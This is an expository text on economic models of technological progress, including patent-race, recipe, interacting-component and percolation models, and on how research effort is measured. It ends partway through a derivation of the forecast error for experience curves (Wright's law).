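*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) applies the record calculation to a whole economy. Over three decades, the number of scientists and engineers in American industrial research had grown enormously, while domestic patent applications had stayed roughly flat. In the model, each idea is a random draw, and an inventor can patent it only if it beats all earlier ideas for the same good. The number of patents per year is then proportional to current research divided by the stock of all past research. That ratio settles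 at a constant when research grows at a constant rate, so the number of patents levels off even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

How much each patent adds to productivity depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly ideas become rarer as their quality rises. Suppose an idea's quality exceeds x with probability x^(−β). This is a Pareto distribution, which also describes city sizes and large incomes. Its tail is thick, so outstanding ideas are rare but not vanishingly rare. After n ideas, the best has a quality of about n^(1/β).

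We use the letter β because the idea production function gives the same power of cumulative research when researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Muth's γ is also the same constant, since a cost below c is a quality above 1/c.

Progress slows further when the tail is thinner. If the chance of exceeding quality x falls exponentially, as e^(−x), the quality of the best of n ideas grows only with the logarithm of n. If quality has a ceiling, the best idea gradually approaches it. The table gives the quality that one new idea has a 1 in n chance of exceeding, which is roughly the quality of the best of n ideas.

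| Trials | Expected records | Pareto tail, β = 2 | Exponential tail | Evenly spread between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 32 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 100 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |

Under the exponential tail, research that grows tenfold each decade adds the same 2.3 units each decade, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Kortum proved that only under the Pareto distribution does a patent bring the same average percentage improvement at every level of technology. The published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997), keeps the Pareto assumption, which makes the growth rate of productivity proportional to that of the research stock.

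Kortum reports that econometric estimates of 1/β were generally below 0.1, in which case doubling all past research would raise productivity by at most 7%. With a value in that range, his 1994 model could match the share of people working in research, but industrial research then accounted for only 10–20% of productivity growth.

Charles Jones, who proposed the idea production function, was uncomfortable having to assume a Pareto tail. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gets steady growth from a thin tail by treating ideas as combinations of ingredients. If each of N ingredients can be included in a recipe or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes, so ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make over a million. With an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes. That logarithm is proportional to N, so doubling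 the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe, and exponential growth in the number of ingredients produces exponential growth in productivity.

This works only if researchers can find out which of the 2^N recipes is best, and nobody can test a billion recipes. Martin Weitzman had earlier modelled growth as limited by the capacity to process combinations. George Akerlof reportedly raised a related objection at a seminar, asking whether most combinations aren't like chicken ice cream.

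Jones's version predicts that steady growth needs an exponentially rising number of improvements, because improvements from a thin tail are small, whereas under Kortum's model a constant number is enough. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications per year have all risen substantially, and counts this in favour of combinations. But Kortum was trying to explain why patenting had not risen. His series left out patents by foreign inventors, which would have given it a clear upward trend, and *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* notes that applications rose sharply from the mid-1980s after three flat decades. This test is therefore a weak way to choose between tails, because the result depends on the period and on whose patents are counted.

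### Products with interacting parts

A technology usually consists of many parts, and changing one tends to disrupt others. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 1998) models production as a recipe, a complete description of the engineering process. Changing one step of the recipe also changes the cost of the steps that interact with it. When the researchers simulated learning on a shop floor, they could choose parameters that made the model's experience curves match observed ones, which is a fairly lenient test of the model.

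McNerney and colleagues stripped down this model until they could solve it. Their example of a component is the step "move a box across a room", which a factory might do by forklift at first and by conveyor belt later. Each component affects d components, counting itself. A trial goes as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new costs for it and for the d − 1 others that it affects.
3. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise keep all the old ones.

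As in Muth's model, the chance that one new cost is below c is proportional to c^γ. For the sum of d new costs to come in below the current level C, all d of them have to be low at once. The chance of that is proportional to C^γ multiplied by itself d times, or C^(γd). A successful trial lowers cost by an amount that is itself proportional to C. Multiplying the two gives the average change per trial, where K is a constant:

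dC/dn = −K × C^(γd) × C = −K × C^(γd+1)

Dividing both sides by C^(γd+1) and adding up over the trials gives, once n is large,

C ∝ n^(−1/(γd))

The exponent is −1/(γd). If γ is 1, each doubling of trials halves the cost when the components are independent (d = 1), cuts it by 21% when d = 3, and cuts it by 7% when d = 10. More connections slow progress because more things have to go right at once in each trial.

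The number of components affects how many trials are needed before steady improvement begins, but it doesn't affect the exponent. Each trial changes one part of the product, so if the components are independent, a machine with a hundred components needs ten times as many trials as a machine with ten to achieve the same percentage reduction. After that, both improve by the same percentage each time their total number of trials doubles.

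In real designs, some components have many more connections than others. McNerney and colleagues show, for example, a car's brake system with 13 very unevenly linked components. A component can improve in any trial that redraws its cost, so its fastest route to improvement is through whichever component affects it and the fewest others. The components whose fastest route is slowest become bottlenecks. Their cost comes to dominate the total, so their d determines the exponent.

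The bottlenecks also determine how steady progress is. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs, 50,000 times each. In one, four components tied as the slowest, and total cost fell fairly smoothly because improvements to the four averaged out. In another, a single component was the bottleneck, so cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped steeply when a rare trial improved that component. An analyst who had only one such history might mistake a flat stretch for the end of progress, or a drop for the start of a faster trend.

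### Dead ends and bursts

In the models so far, more trials always bring improvement eventually, because every draw has some chance of finding something better, however far the search has progressed. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen dropped that assumption in *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (2005), which draws on the theory of how fluids move through porous material. In their model, techniques are cells on a grid, and each cell is randomly set as workable or not. Firms try cells at random, but only within a certain distance of the best techniques in use.

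If too few cells are workable, the search gets stuck, and more effort in the same neighbourhood achieves nothing. Above a critical share of workable cells, an unbroken path of them lets the search continue. Silverberg and Verspagen found that widening the search radius makes getting stuck less likely and speeds up innovation until the rate levels off. In grids with many workable cells, however, a medium radius did worse than a short or long one because research was duplicated. The constant λ in the idea production function allows for such duplication, but it doesn't arise in Muth's model, where every trial is a fresh draw.

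Real innovations cluster in time more than they would by chance, and their importance is very unequal. The grid could explain this because one cell can block the way to a large workable region, so search near it yields little for a long time and then a great deal at once. The sizes of innovations in the simulations were highly skewed, and near the critical share they could resemble a Pareto distribution.

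### Records in games and machine learning

McNerney and colleagues proposed a direct test of their model but did not carry it out in that paper. Engineers already chart which parts of a product affect which others, so an analyst could calculate d for many technologies and see whether those with larger values improved more slowly. McNerney and colleagues saw three obstacles. Nobody can measure γ independently, so the test has to assume that it is the same everywhere or averages out. A chart of a car's main systems will give a different d from a chart of its individual parts. The analyst also has to count the trials, for which cumulative production, investment, research spending and even time are all rough substitutes.

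Records can be easier to study than costs. Speedrunners compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible, and a public website stores their record times with dates. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,731 of these records in 25 categories, each containing at least 50 records. If attempts were independent draws made at a constant rate, the gaps between records would grow on average by a factor of about 2.7 each time. The gaps in the data were roughly constant, or at most grew slowly. Erdil and Sevilla thought the mismatch was too obvious to need a statistical test.

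Fifty records from independent draws would take around 3 × 10^21 attempts. Players have made far fewer, so later attempts must come from a better distribution than earlier ones, because players practise and copy each other's routes.

Speedrunning records have been more frequent than the simplest search model predicts, and their sizes don't fit it either. With a power-law tail, the model predicts the same average percentage improvement from each record. In speedrunning, the percentage shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number of records already set, so the fortieth record in a category brought about half the improvement of the twentieth. Some shrinkage is to be expected, because no game can be finished in zero seconds, but the simplest model doesn't allow for it.

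Erdil and Sevilla applied the same analysis to machine-learning benchmarks, using results published up to November 2021. They converted error rates to a scale on which going from 2% to 1% is about as large a gain as going from 20% to 11%. Successive improvements shrank here too, though more slowly, with the eighth about two-thirds the size of the fourth. When they held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size, their average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement.

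That is useful for forecasting, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism. A version in which improvements shrank exponentially did nearly as well, with an error of 10.8%, and no benchmark had more than 13 improvements to learn from. Benchmark records, like speedrunning records, also came more regularly than draws at a constant rate would produce. The field was growing, so the rate was surely not constant, but growth alone could explain the regularity only if it were very fast. For a benchmark with two new records a year, the number of trials would have to rise about sevenfold every year.

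One could make the search model fit the records by choosing a suitable growth rate for trials, as Jones does with combinations. Erdil and Sevilla object that the model can fit any series of records if both the tail and the sampling rate can be chosen freely, so a good fit would explain very little. They also fitted an equation like the idea production function directly to the speedrunning data, but the fit was poor.

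### Many mechanisms for one curve

The same objection applies to smooth cost curves. A learning rate of 21% could come from a single component with γ = 3, or from components with γ = 1 that each affect three. A measured exponent gives only the product γd, but anyone trying to speed up progress needs to know whether γ or d is large. Redesigning a product so that its parts interact less would help only if d is large.

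The model also doesn't specify what kind of effort to count. McNerney and colleagues present it as a generic model that can describe learning by doing, research or capital investment, as long as these lead to trial and error. It therefore applies widely, but a good fit can't show whether production or research brought the cost down.

Some explanations involve no search for new techniques. In Jovanovic (1995), a worker repeats a task and gathers evidence about which action is best, so productivity rises because the worker makes smaller mistakes with the existing technology. Jovanovic also mentions a popular shortcut in which productivity closes a constant fraction of its remaining gap to a ceiling each period. Over a short, noisy stretch of data, that curve can look much like a power law, but unlike a power law it levels off at the ceiling.

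To tell such mechanisms apart, an analyst needs evidence beyond the average curve. Search models predict particular waiting times and step sizes, as the speedrunning data show, and McNerney and colleagues' model predicts that the exponent will change when engineers change how the parts connect. To test whether effort causes progress at all, the analyst also needs cases where effort changed for reasons unrelated to progress.

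The search models give a plausible reason to expect diminishing returns. In these models, the exponent depends on how fast the odds of success fall as a technology improves, so we can work out what would change the exponent.

### Shifting and directing the search

Suppose a factory with γ = 3 has made 1,000 trials and brought cost down to 0.1. A new material then halves the cost of every possible technique. A trial with the new material is 2^3, or 8, times as likely to beat any given cost as a trial without it.

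| Total trials | Cost without the new material | Cost with it | Cut from the last doubling, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 0.079 | 0.048 | 52% |
| 4,000 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 29% |
| 8,000 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 24% |

The learning rate jumps and then drifts back towards 21%. A forecaster who fitted a curve just after the shift would greatly overestimate future improvement. In the long run, a single shift lowers the whole curve without changing its exponent.

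Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as search in a given distribution and basic research as what shifts the distribution. If the amount of each stays constant, repeated shifts mean that technology eventually improves at the pace of basic knowledge, and the amount of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind. If the shifts lower all costs by a steady percentage h each year, total progress is the sum of h and the gain from extra trials, which is Nordhaus's equation with its time term. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that the models of Muth, Auerswald and colleagues, and McNerney and colleagues leave out this exchange between science and technology.

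Directing the search better doesn't necessarily change the exponent either. If engineers can rule out half of all trials as hopeless, each remaining trial is as useful as two undirected ones, and the curve shifts by one doubling. The exponent changes only if direction helps more as the technology improves.

Returns to effort could stay constant if engineers start from the current design instead of drawing a new one, an extension that McNerney and colleagues suggest. Suppose a trial changes cost by anything between −10% and +10%, with all values equally likely however good the design already is. Half the trials succeed, with an average cut of 5%, so cost falls by about 2.5% per trial and reaches 8% of its starting level after 100 trials. Returns don't diminish in this case, which corresponds to β = 0. The assumption is extreme because it requires small changes to keep working half the time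 forever, and local search often gets stuck on Silverberg and Verspagen's grid.

Production may help to direct the search. von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How learning by doing is done*, traced 27 problems that affected two new kinds of process machine in their first years of use, and concluded that running the machines was central to discovering the problems. People running such a factory find out where to look as well as trying things at random. Recent success can also direct the search. In *Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces*, which extends the percolation model, simulated firms compare progress in nearby regions and tend to move to where it has recently been fastest. If researchers behave like this, fast progress attracts effort as well as resulting from it, whereas a simple model would treat effort only as the cause.

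## Measuring progress and the effort behind it

Nobody records the trials that search models count, so a modeller has to choose a substitute for them, as well as a measure of the resulting improvement. These choices can greatly affect the results. For example, the same 78 years of data on milk can give a learning rate of about 20% or 83%, depending on what the modeller assumes about the years before the record starts.

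### What counts as progress

The usual measure of progress is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. Nagy and colleagues chose it because it applies to products as different as beer and transistors. Adjusting for inflation matters over long periods. If a product's price stays at $100 for ten years while prices in general rise 3% a year, it becomes 26% cheaper in real terms.

Cost figures are often unavailable, so much of the data on "cost" consists of prices. This is harmless if the price is always the same multiple of cost, because a constant multiple shifts the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. But firms that expect to learn may set prices strategically. Suppose a firm sells a product for $60 when each unit costs $100 to make, and five years later it still charges $60 but has cut the cost to $50. Its prices show no progress, although its cost has halved. If a firm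 instead starts with a high margin and loses it to competitors, its prices overstate progress. Lafond and colleagues note that prices give a biased picture whenever they grow at a different rate from costs.

Even true costs can change for reasons unrelated to technology. Solar electricity became more expensive for some years before 2013, partly because the cost of materials rose, and industry experts expected the long-run decline to resume.

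Progress can also be measured by performance, which is sometimes a more natural measure than cost. But most products have several kinds of performance. A computer has speed, storage capacity and size, and one car may be faster while another is cheaper. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that no single number covers all of this. Buyers' priorities may also change, for example from cost in one decade to speed in the next.

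The thing a fixed unit counts can also change over time. A transistor in a modern chip behaves quite differently from the separate component that engineers once soldered onto a board. To limit this problem, Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its functional unit stayed the same throughout its record.

The choice of unit affects both axes of an experience curve. Suppose a factory's cost per chip never changes, the number of transistors on each chip doubles every two years, and the number of chips sold grows 10% a year. If we count chips, the factory makes no progress and its learning rate is zero. If we count transistors, unit cost falls 29% a year while cumulative production grows about 56% a year, which gives a learning rate of 42%. Most people would call the second description more sensible, but packing more transistors onto a chip both lowers the cost per transistor and raises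 the number made, so one engineering advance appears both as progress and as the experience that supposedly caused it.

### What counts as effort

Cumulative production is the easiest measure of effort to find for manufactured goods, but production figures aren't available for some technologies. Lafond and colleagues had to drop DNA sequencing from their data because they couldn't find any. For a field driven by research, spending is closer to what the modeller wants to measure, but it may rise because there are more researchers or only because researchers are better paid.

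The standard remedy is to divide spending by a wage. Suppose a laboratory's budget rises from $100 million to $400 million while the salary of a typical researcher rises from $50,000 to $100,000. The budget could pay 2,000 researchers before and can pay 4,000 now, so effort has doubled. If consumer prices rose only 50% over the same period, adjusting the budget for consumer prices instead would overstate the increase in effort as 2.7-fold.

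Economists call the result the number of effective researchers. Someone paid twice the typical wage counts as two researchers, on the assumption that the employer is paying for quality, and money spent on equipment counts as if it had been spent on hiring people. Treating equipment this way is awkward when it takes up a large and changing share of the budget, as computing power does in AI.

Patents are an attractive measure because patent offices keep long and detailed records. But patents, unlike salaries, are an output of research rather than an input, and modellers disagree about how to use them. Magee and colleagues used them to measure effort, while Kortum's model treats them as a result of effort.

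In *Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies*, Bettencourt, Trancik and Kaur (2013) also treated patents as an outcome. They sought to explain why energy patents had risen sharply during the preceding decade, especially in renewables, although public research funding had stayed low. Their model relates patents to research funding and market size, each of which makes the other more effective. Growing sales of wind turbines and solar panels could therefore explain much of the increase in patents that funding alone could not.

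This shows why public funding shouldn't be the only measure of effort. As markets grew, firms had more reason to do their own research, which a government's budget doesn't include. A modeller who looked only at the budget would conclude that researchers had suddenly become much more productive.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure research effort across many fields. It calculates the number of effective researchers in each field by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by that number. If 100 researchers once raised performance 5% a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

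For computer chips, the measure of progress was transistor density, which had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. The measure of effort was research spending by Intel and more than two dozen other chip firms and equipment makers. By 2014 the number of effective researchers had grown more than eighteen-fold, while density was still growing at its old rate, so research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year, to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

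"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in crops by yields per acre. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on improving corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold, while the growth rate of yields changed far less, so research productivity fell. It fell less under a broader definition of research that includes work on herbicides and pesticides, because effort by that definition grew more slowly.

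Medicine has no obvious quantity that should grow by a constant percentage, so Bloom and colleagues counted new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that American regulators had not approved before. Between 1970 and about 2015, research effort rose about ninefold and approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of about five. Counting approvals gives minor and major drugs equal weight. They also looked at years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, measuring research by scientific publications or clinical trials. Productivity fell much more steeply when they counted trials than when they counted publications.

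Their measure for the US economy as a whole fell by about 5% a year, and their measure for individual firms fell by 8–10%. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that applied the method outside the United States and also found a decline.

Research effort has produced unusually large gains in chips, even though the chip result sounds the most dramatic. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is about 21.5 doublings, or a roughly three-million-fold rise. In Jones's idea production function with λ = 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so β must be about 0.19 for that rise in A to cut productivity by a factor of 18. The return to research effort, 1/β, is then about 5, so 1% more researchers eventually makes chips about 5% denser. Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

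Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on this work, called exponential growth an odd baseline for deciding whether ideas have become "harder" to find. Its figures are 25 doublings of chip density, which made chips 32 million times denser, and 25 times as many researchers. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density adds 32 million times as much density as the first doubling did. With 25 times as many researchers, each one therefore adds over a million times as much density as their predecessors did. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't change any forecast, because the value of β doesn't depend on which word is used.

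### Are ideas really the bottleneck?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a more serious objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Inferring from slow economic growth that ideas are getting harder to find requires assuming that growth in ideas translates one-for-one into growth in output. Changes in regulation or market structure could slow output growth even if laboratories work as well as ever. The equation's fit doesn't show that ideas are getting harder to find either, because Bloom and colleagues can match the data for any industry or period by giving it its own β.

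Fort and colleagues therefore measured ideas directly, by counting patents. They linked American patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Among companies listed on the stock market, patents per dollar of research fell, as earlier economists had found. But listed companies' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%, and among all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. So did the number per dollar of patents cited by later inventors at other firms, and of "breakthrough" patents, which also rose among listed companies.

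They also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, when a firm spent 1% more on research, it got about 0.26% more patents. By the 2010s, it got about 0.48% more. This doesn't show that the extra spending caused the patents, since another factor could have raised both. But to explain the trend, that factor would have to have grown stronger over the decades.

The census research surveys over-represent large manufacturers, whose share of patenting was shrinking, so Fort and colleagues tried other measures of effort, including the payroll of research laboratories and a firm's total payroll. The response of patents to effort was still generally flat or rising. Growth in a firm's patents also continued to predict growth in its sales per worker, but the growth in sales per worker that remained after allowing for patents declined.

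This argument has a gap because firms don't patent all their ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. The unpatented ones could matter more for growth and could be getting scarcer.

The two sides also measure research output differently. Bloom and colleagues use the percentage improvement in a technology, while Fort and colleagues use the number of new patents. Suppose each patent adds the same absolute amount to A, and λ = 1. Then patents per unit of effort are proportional to A^(1−β), while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, is proportional to A^(−β). With β = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in A multiplies patents per researcher by ten and cuts research productivity to a tenth of its earlier level, so both findings could be true of the same field. Rising patents per dollar would be evidence against a β above 1, but not against one between 0 and 1. They would contradict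 every positive β only if each patent brought the same percentage improvement, as in Kortum's model.

The objection about output is also weak for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured their density rather than their sales. It matters most for the figures on firms and the whole economy.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) raises a related challenge, using data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. It argues that if research productivity at firms were falling 8–10% a year, managers would notice and cut their research budgets, but real research spending has grown. A firm with a growing market may find even difficult research worth paying for, so this argument isn't decisive. The paper's stronger evidence is its estimates that firms' output became substantially more responsive to their research and that the return on an extra dollar of research roughly doubled.

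However, a firm can earn that return by taking customers from a rival. Ando and colleagues infer that research has become more effective but that its results now go out of date faster, as competitors overtake one another. They measure output by revenue, which reflects the value of research to the firm better than it reflects how far the technology advanced.

Even if the fall in research productivity is real, it could have causes other than ideas getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, in which average productivity falls because a growing research sector draws in people who are less suited to research. That decline ends once the share of people in research stops rising, so a forecaster who attributed it to a permanent β would be too pessimistic about later years.

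### Lags and forgetting

An equation such as Wright's law uses a stock of effort, so the modeller has to add up the yearly figures and decide when each year's effort starts to count. Lafond and colleagues use a one-year lag. They tried slightly different constructions and found that their overall results barely changed.

A lag matters only when the growth rate of effort changes. If effort grows steadily at 10% a year, a three-year lag makes the stock 25% smaller at every date, which shifts the line without changing its slope.

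Modellers also have to decide whether old effort loses its value, as in Klaassen and colleagues' knowledge stock, or keeps it forever, as in Wright's law. The late rise in labour per B-17 could be a sign of forgetting, but there was no similar rise in labour per M-20.

Ando and colleagues prefer the word obsolescence for research, because knowledge doesn't wear out like a machine but loses commercial value when somebody finds something better. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979, soon faced more than 18 rivals and lost its lead after Lotus brought out a better design in 1983. VisiCalc's maker lost much of the value of its research, but the knowledge was not lost to the field, and Lotus may well have built on it. An obsolescence rate that suits a firm's accounts is therefore probably too high for a model of the whole field.

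Nobody measures the rate well, so researchers usually try several. Ando and colleagues used values from 10% to 30% a year. For rates in this range, the table shows how much the knowledge stock changes over the next ten years in a field whose research spending has grown 5% a year for a long time.

| Obsolescence per year | Spending keeps growing 5% | Spending frozen at last year's level | Spending halved |
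|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +63% | +48% | +24% |
| 10% | +63% | +28% | −19% |
| 30% | +63% | +11% | −43% |

As long as research spending grows steadily, the rate at which knowledge becomes obsolete doesn't affect how fast the stock of knowledge grows. Estimates of how output responds to research therefore hardly depend on this rate, and it is almost impossible to infer from a history of steady growth. But if the budget is cut, the forecast depends heavily on it. With no obsolescence, halving the budget only slows progress, but if 30% of knowledge becomes obsolete each year, the same cut shrinks the stock by over two-fifths in a decade.

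### The years before the record starts

Most records begin well after the technology did. If the modeller adds up effort only from the first recorded year, the stock starts far too small and appears to double several times in the first few years, when it was actually growing much more slowly.

Lafond and colleagues fill the gap with a method from the literature on research spending. Let q be production in the first recorded year, and suppose production had always grown at a yearly rate g. Production one year earlier was q/(1 + g), two years earlier it was q/(1 + g)², and so on back. The missing stock is the sum

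q/(1 + g) + q/(1 + g)² + q/(1 + g)³ + …

Each term is 1/(1 + g) times the one before, so this is a geometric series, and it adds up to

Q₀ = q/g

With 10% growth, Q₀ is q/0.1, so the output missing from the record is ten times the first year's output. About half of it was produced in the seven years before the record begins, which makes the assumption of constant growth fairly easy to defend. Solar panel production grew about 37% a year in Lafond and colleagues' data, so its missing output is only 2.7 times the first year's, and any error in that estimate soon becomes small relative to the recorded output.

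If knowledge also becomes obsolete at a rate δ, the same reasoning gives a starting stock of q/(g + δ). With 10% growth and 15% obsolescence, the starting stock is four years of first-year effort instead of ten, because less of the knowledge from earlier years is still useful.

The formula breaks down as growth approaches zero. Lafond and colleagues had to leave out electric ranges because production had not grown and the formula would have divided by zero. They kept milk, which has a 78-year record that tracks a measure of performance rather than cost. Milk production grew only about 0.8% a year, so the formula gives a starting stock worth about 125 years of first-year output. More than half of that comes from over 80 years before the record begins. Farmers certainly produced milk then, but it is unclear how much their experience contributed to modern dairy farming.

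Because the starting stock was so large, cumulative production grew just 0.7% a year, while performance improved about 2% a year. The Wright exponent has to be very large for 0.7% growth in experience to produce 2% improvement, and Lafond and colleagues estimate it at −2.59. This corresponds to a learning rate of 83% per doubling, compared with 20% for aircraft assembly.

Without the correction, the cumulative total would have grown from one year's output to about 108 years' worth. Comparing only the first and last years would then give an exponent of about −0.33 and a learning rate of 20%. This result looks much more reasonable, but only because the calculation assumes that no milk was produced before the record began.

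The choice hardly matters for a forecast in which milk production keeps growing at its usual pace, since the corrected curve reproduces the 2% trend. But it matters a great deal for policy, because an exponent of −2.59, taken literally, means that permanently doubling annual milk production would immediately raise the yearly improvement from 2% to about 4%. Lafond and colleagues applied the correction to every product for consistency, but they say it may not be meaningful for all of them.

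### Catching a bad measure

Counting how many times cumulative production doubled in the data quickly identifies cases like milk. Milk's cumulative production rose by about 70% in 78 years, so its 83% learning rate describes a doubling that never happened. Cumulative production of transistors, by contrast, doubled about 31 times in 38 years. Any exponent much more negative than −1 should be checked the same way, because it usually means that cumulative production has barely grown. Cars have the most negative exponent in Lafond and colleagues' data, at −2.83, and their experience, based on distance driven, grew only 2.7% a year.

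A modeller can also rebuild the stock under other defensible assumptions and see whether the result changes. Halving or doubling the starting stock would hardly affect the result for solar panels but would greatly change the result for milk. Ando and colleagues' finding that returns to research doubled holds at every obsolescence rate they tried.

An effort series can also count different people from those who made the progress, which is harder to notice. Data from listed companies gave the wrong sign for the trend in patents per research dollar because so much patenting had moved elsewhere. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, so a count of research in manufacturing would miss the work behind most recent breakthroughs. A survey's coverage can change too. The American research survey mainly covered large manufacturers until 1992, when it added small firms and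 several other industries. Adding up the raw returns would show a jump in effort that year, even if no firm had hired anyone. Ando and colleagues reweighted the later surveys to resemble the earlier ones.

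## Fitting the model and calculating the forecast error

With one series for cost and another for cumulative production, anyone can fit Wright's law by drawing the best straight line through the points on logarithmic scales. The line gives a single cost for each level of production, but doesn't show how wrong that cost might be. Lafond and colleagues worked out how to calculate the likely error too, even for products with short records. Their procedure has five steps:

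1. Take logarithms of cost and cumulative production, and calculate how much each changed from year to year.
2. Estimate the Wright exponent from those changes.
3. Measure how far the yearly changes in cost scatter around the changes that the exponent predicts.
4. Choose a path for future production and calculate the central forecast along it.
5. Calculate how the error grows with the length of the forecast, and turn it into a range.

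### Levels or yearly changes

Most studies of experience curves skip the first step and use the levels of the two series:

log C = log a + ω log Q + noise

Each point is one year, and the modeller picks the a and ω that minimise the squared distances between the points and the line. Lafond and colleagues use changes instead. If Y is the change in log C over a year and X is the change in log Q over the same year, then

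Y = ωX + noise

The two equations describe the same curve when there is no noise, but they give different forecasts after a shock. Suppose the fitted line puts this year's price at $1.00, the actual price is $1.30, and growth in production should cut the price by 10% next year. The levels equation predicts $0.90, because it treats the extra 30 cents as temporary. The changes equation predicts $1.17, because it applies the 10% cut to the actual price. It treats every shock as permanent, so the price can drift far from the original line over time.

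The levels equation can also fit well by accident. Because of Sahal's identity, a steady fall in cost and steady growth in production give a straight line even if neither causes the other. The regression then has a high R-squared, which is the share of the variation in cost that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. But if both trends are smooth, forty yearly points contain little more information than the two slopes. Statisticians call this a spurious regression. It can also happen when the two series drift at random, because a series that has drifted upwards tends to stay up for years.

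The residuals, or distances between the points and the line, can reveal a spurious regression. They should change sign fairly often, but in a spurious regression they tend to keep the same sign for years. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this. It is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and near 0 when each one almost repeats the last. A statistic lower than R-squared is a common warning sign, and Lafond and colleagues found this in about half of their 51 technologies.

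Two other checks also supported the changes equation. The levels equation generally left more variation unexplained, and an augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which checks whether cost tends to return to the fitted line, generally found no such tendency. Lafond and colleagues also thought it more reasonable in theory that growth in experience brings progress than that a given amount of experience fixes the level of technology. They admit that such statistical tests are unreliable on short series, so the evidence is a reason to prefer the changes equation but doesn't prove it right.

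### Estimating the exponent and the noise

The estimate of ω is the value that minimises the squared errors in Y = ωX:

ω = (sum of X × Y) / (sum of X²)

Here is the calculation for an invented product with three yearly changes.

| Year | X (production) | Y (cost) | X × Y | X² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.005 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.030 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.09 | −0.018 | 0.04 |
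| Sum | | | −0.053 | 0.14 |

The exponent is −0.053/0.14, or −0.38, which is a learning rate of 23%. The second year has nine times the weight of the first, because cumulative production grew three times as fast. The variance of the noise, σ² (sigma squared), comes from what is left over:

σ² = (sum of (Y − ωX)²) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of yearly changes. In the example σ is 0.016, so costs typically miss the prediction by about 1.6% a year.

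The equation has no constant term, so when cumulative production doesn't grow, it predicts no change in cost. If X is the same number r every year, the formula for ω reduces to the average of Y divided by r, which is Sahal's identity again. Any steady fall in cost then produces a negative exponent, whatever caused the fall. Adding a constant would allow for falls unrelated to production, as in Nordhaus's equation, but when X barely varies, the regression can't separate the constant from ωX. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, using changes is not a good solution to the problem of spurious regression. The main benefit of using changes is a more realistic account of the errors.

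For solar modules, the yearly scatter of price changes around a constant rate of decline is 0.153. Predicting each year's change from the growth in cumulative production instead reduces the scatter to 0.145, only about 5% less. Most of the yearly movement in solar prices is noise under either model.

That noise isn't quite independent from year to year, partly because yearly data are often averages over the year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives this reason for the time-trend version of the method. Suppose a price drops from $100 to $80 on 1 July and then stays there. The yearly averages are $100, $90 and $80, so a single drop looks like two falls in a row.

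Lafond and colleagues allow for this by making each year's noise the sum of a new shock u and a fraction ρ of the previous year's shock. (This ρ has nothing to do with the research exponent in the two-factor curve.) Over a long forecast, each shock counts 1 + ρ times, once when it arrives and partly again a year later. The variance per year is then (1 + ρ)² times the variance of u, whereas the yearly scatter in the data has a variance of only 1 + ρ² times that of u. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would therefore understate the long-run variance by a factor of

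(1 + ρ)² / (1 + ρ²)

Most records are too short to estimate ρ reliably for each product, so Lafond and colleagues left out nine estimates close to 1 or −1 and used the average of the rest, 0.19. This makes the factor 1.37, which widens forecast ranges by about 17% on the logarithmic scale.

### Two sources of forecast error

Let τ (tau) be the number of years ahead and G the total growth in log Q over those years. Ignoring the correlation for now, the future cost is

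log C (future) = log C (now) + ωG + the sum of τ shocks

The forecaster doesn't know the shocks, and has only an estimate of ω, written ω̂. The forecast is log C (now) + ω̂G, so its error is

(ω − ω̂) × G + the sum of τ shocks

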